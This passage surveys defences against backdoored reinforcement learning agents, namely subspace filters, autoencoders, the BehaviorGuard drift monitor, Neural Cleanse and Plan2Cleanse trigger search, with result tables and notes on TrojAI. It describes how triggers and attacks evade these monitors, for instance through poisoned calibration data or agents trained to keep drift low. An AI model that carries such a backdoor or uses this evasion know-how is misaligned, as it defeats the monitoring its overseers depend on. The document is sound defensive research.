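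These results largely follow from how the researchers built the trigger. They removed the part that resembles normal variation, so the trigger lay entirely in $E^\perp$. A filter that deletes everything in $E^\perp$ will remove such a trigger if it has estimated the subspace well.

Uddin and colleagues then used the whole trigger, including the part inside the safe subspace. They describe each trigger by the length of its part in $E^\perp$ divided by its total length. They also tried an autoencoder, a network trained on clean observations to compress and rebuild its input.

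| Attack | Part of the trigger in $E^\perp$ | Loss recovered by the filter | Loss recovered by the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Inception | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

(Another table in the paper gives 7.5% for SleeperNets and the filter.)

A trigger's component in $E^\perp$ is perpendicular to its component in the safe subspace, so a trigger with 67% of its length in $E^\perp$ still has about 74% of its length in the safe subspace. The filter's alarm was also close to chance on the three triggers that the filter couldn't remove, with AUCs from 0.52 to 0.62. For TrojDRL, the filter often corrected triggered observations less than clean ones.

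A small neural network perfectly separated triggered from clean observations for all four attacks, but it was trained on examples of both, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't have any triggered examples. The autoencoder needs only clean data, so its result is more useful. That result suggests that a defence can remove triggers that the linear filter can't.

Recovery is easy in this task, though, because only one of the agent's two actions is harmful. A defence that fed the agent the same average observation every time would probably do nearly as well, since the agent would keep choosing the other action. The experiment therefore can't show how much useful information the filter or the autoencoder preserves.

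For radio measurements, the assumption that triggers lie in $E^\perp$ is only partly reasonable. Signal strength, error rate and data rate tend to change together, so clean observations cluster in a few directions. An attacker who rewrites the data feed can choose a trigger that breaks these patterns, but does not have to. An attacker with only a phone could produce ordinary combinations of measurements, which the filter has to let through. Those combinations also occur when honest customers have poor reception, so a backdoor that uses one as its trigger might activate during the buyer's tests.

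The filter also depends on trustworthy calibration data. When 10% of the calibration observations contained the whole BadRL trigger, the filter's recovery fell from 99.9% to zero because it then treated the trigger as normal.

### Watching the agent's actions

BehaviorGuard (May 2026) ignores the observation and monitors the probabilities that the agent gives to its actions. In clean runs, Yu and colleagues record the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of each action's probability. At each later step, with $p_k$ the current probability of action $k$, they compute a drift score:

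$$\text{BDS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\frac{p_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k + \epsilon}\right)^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is now a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose an agent normally gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A step with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 scores 1. If a trigger changes the probabilities to 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, the step scores about 29. BehaviorGuard decides whether a run looks backdoored by combining the average score with the share of steps that have unusual scores.

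BehaviorGuard can also intervene while the agent is running. If the drift score is too high for five steps in a row, it replaces the agent's action half the time with the most common action at that time step in clean runs.

The following table, with figures from Yu and colleagues, gives average scores in two Atari games with TrojDRL's patch. It includes Neural Cleanse, a defence from image classification, and SHINE, a 2024 defence that reconstructs the trigger and retrains the agent.

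| | Breakout, clean | Breakout, with trigger | Space Invaders, clean | Space Invaders, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 445 | 33 | 722 | 114 |
| Neural Cleanse | 253 | 23 | 318 | 397 |
| Safe subspace | 212 | 221 | 282 | 429 |
| SHINE | 506 | 571 | 880 | 952 |
| BehaviorGuard | 465 | 518 | 775 | 783 |

The safe-subspace filter removed most of the patch's effect here, but it also more than halved the scores in clean games. *Plan2Cleanse* reports a much smaller drop in a different test with shorter Breakout games, where the agent scored 21.5 in clean games with the filter and 22.9 without it. The size of the drop may therefore depend heavily on how researchers set up the filter.

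BehaviorGuard also worked against triggers that need no access to the agent's input. In the contests from *BACKDOORL*, the opponent's movements are the trigger. The attack lowered the victim's win rate in the blocking game from 48.7% to 18.3%, and the defence raised it to 47.8%. In the four-legged race, the win rate fell from 49.9% to 18.8% and rose to 49.7% with the defence. For these contests, the researchers added a measure of how abruptly the drift scores change. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector caught 88% to 92% of triggered episodes.

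Yu and colleagues also tried a patch that moves through the four corners of the screen in four consecutive steps. BehaviorGuard recovered 98% of the lost performance in that test, and 95% in cooperative games where the trigger was a sequence of other agents' moves. Yu and colleagues didn't test the missing tile or the lava cross, so there is good evidence that BehaviorGuard works against triggers based on movement, but none that it works against a natural pattern in a single observation.

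Some of the recovery is hard to explain. The replacement action depends only on the time step, so in Breakout it doesn't depend on where the ball is. This could still work if clean games go almost the same way each time. The drift score also needs a probability for each action, but the bodies in the *BACKDOORL* contests have continuous controls. The paper reports results for these contests but lists continuous controls as future work, so it is unclear how the researchers computed the score.

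The five-step delay is a more practical weakness. One wrong step can put a robot into lava, and BehaviorGuard would intervene too late. A shorter delay would cause more unnecessary interventions. *PolicyGuard* (2026) proposes a defence that works on single steps. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their own defence may need recalibrating when the environment or opponents change, and they haven't tested it against attackers who train the agent to keep its drift low.

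### Searching for the trigger

Neural Cleanse looks for the trigger. For each possible output, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network give that output whatever else the image shows. An unusually small patch suggests a backdoor, and the defender can then retrain the network to ignore that patch.

Neural Cleanse should work well against TrojDRL's patch, because Kiourti and colleagues took their formula for inserting the patch from Neural Cleanse. But the results are mixed. In Space Invaders, Neural Cleanse more than tripled the score with the trigger but cut the clean score by more than half. In Breakout, it lowered both scores. Yu and colleagues blame inaccurate reconstruction of the trigger. Another possible reason is that the ball in Breakout is only a few pixels in size, so a change of a few pixels can legitimately change the best action. A defence can therefore fail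 against an out-of-distribution trigger, even one with the form it searches for.

*Plan2Cleanse* (May 2026) searches for sequences of an opponent's actions. The defender needs a simulator but no access to the agent's weights. The method uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible moves:

1. From the current state, try an action for the opponent and simulate the agent's response.
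2. Score the sequence by the reward the agent loses.
3. Pass the best score back up the tree, so that later searches concentrate on similar actions.
4. Replay the most damaging sequences to check that they reliably make the agent fail.

The table shows how often the search found at least one working trigger within 1,000 episodes. PolicyCleanse is an earlier defence that trains a separate agent to activate the backdoor. The three network tasks simulate a mobile network in which one phone sends a sequence of crafted signal measurements. The tasks differ in how easily the backdoor activates.

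| | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, four-legged bodies | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Race, two-legged bodies | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Mobile network, backdoor reacts often | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Mobile network, reacts sometimes | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Mobile network, reacts rarely | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

A harmful sequence could also exploit an ordinary weakness in the agent, but the same search found nothing in agents without a backdoor. The sequences it did find were closer to the real trigger than normal movements were.

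After identifying the dangerous actions, Plan2Cleanse monitors for them during use and searches for a better response in the simulator. In the two-legged race, this raised the victim's win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%. An agent without a backdoor won 47.0%, so some of the gain probably comes from the extra planning rather than from neutralising the backdoor. In the four-legged race, the win rate was 31.3% with Plan2Cleanse and 40.3% with PolicyCleanse.

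The planning also takes a lot of computation. Each corrected move takes about 2,000 simulated steps in the races and about 50 in the mobile network. Those 50 steps take 26 milliseconds, which is too slow for the shortest decision intervals of 10 milliseconds but fast enough for longer ones.

For Atari patches, the method divides the screen into 49 squares and fills in one at a time from its surroundings. If the agent's action changes for exactly one square, that square gets a vote, and the square with the most votes probably contains the trigger. With a 4-by-4 checkerboard patch, 60 of 64 votes went to the right square. In Pong games that ended after one point, the average score under attack rose from 0.03 to 0.95, where 1 is a win.

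This search works only on frames that already contain the patch, so a buyer couldn't use it to find a patch before the attacker showed it. Filling in squares might also repair a missing Breakout tile, but the paper doesn't test this.

*Plan2Cleanse* acknowledges that its search can miss rare triggers. The search is guided by drops in reward, so it has little guidance if the agent reacts only to the complete pattern. In Colorful Memory, 1,000 random rooms would have about a 0.01% chance of including the exact nine-square trigger, but about a 9% chance of including a pattern that differs from it in at most two squares, so an agent that also reacts to near matches is easier for defenders to catch.

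### Learning from known backdoors

A defender can also compare a suspicious agent with agents known to be clean or backdoored. Participants build detectors that do this in TrojAI, a challenge run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA and the standards agency NIST. According to Vyas and colleagues, participants in the reinforcement learning part get 300 models for training and testing, and the agents must cross a gridworld containing lava.

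Vyas and colleagues say that the challenge uses in-distribution triggers, but this may not be true of every round. They name two rounds from 2023, LavaWorld in July and Randomized LavaWorld in August, which have the same names as two of Ashcraft and colleagues' environments. If the rounds also used the same triggers as those environments, only the August round had in-distribution triggers, because the LavaWorld trigger rescales every number in the observation.

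Vyas and colleagues report that a 2023 detector by Acharya and colleagues succeeded in both rounds. The detector measures how strongly each input affects the agent's estimate of an action's advantage. According to *Plan2Cleanse*, it then uses a classifier trained on labelled normal and backdoored agents to estimate the probability that an agent has a backdoor.

If the two rounds did use different kinds of trigger, this is some of the best evidence that one method can detect both. But the defender needs many backdoored agents to train the classifier, which may work less well on triggers unlike those in its training set. Vyas and colleagues consider training so many agents impractically expensive for ordinary buyers, who may have only the one agent they bought.
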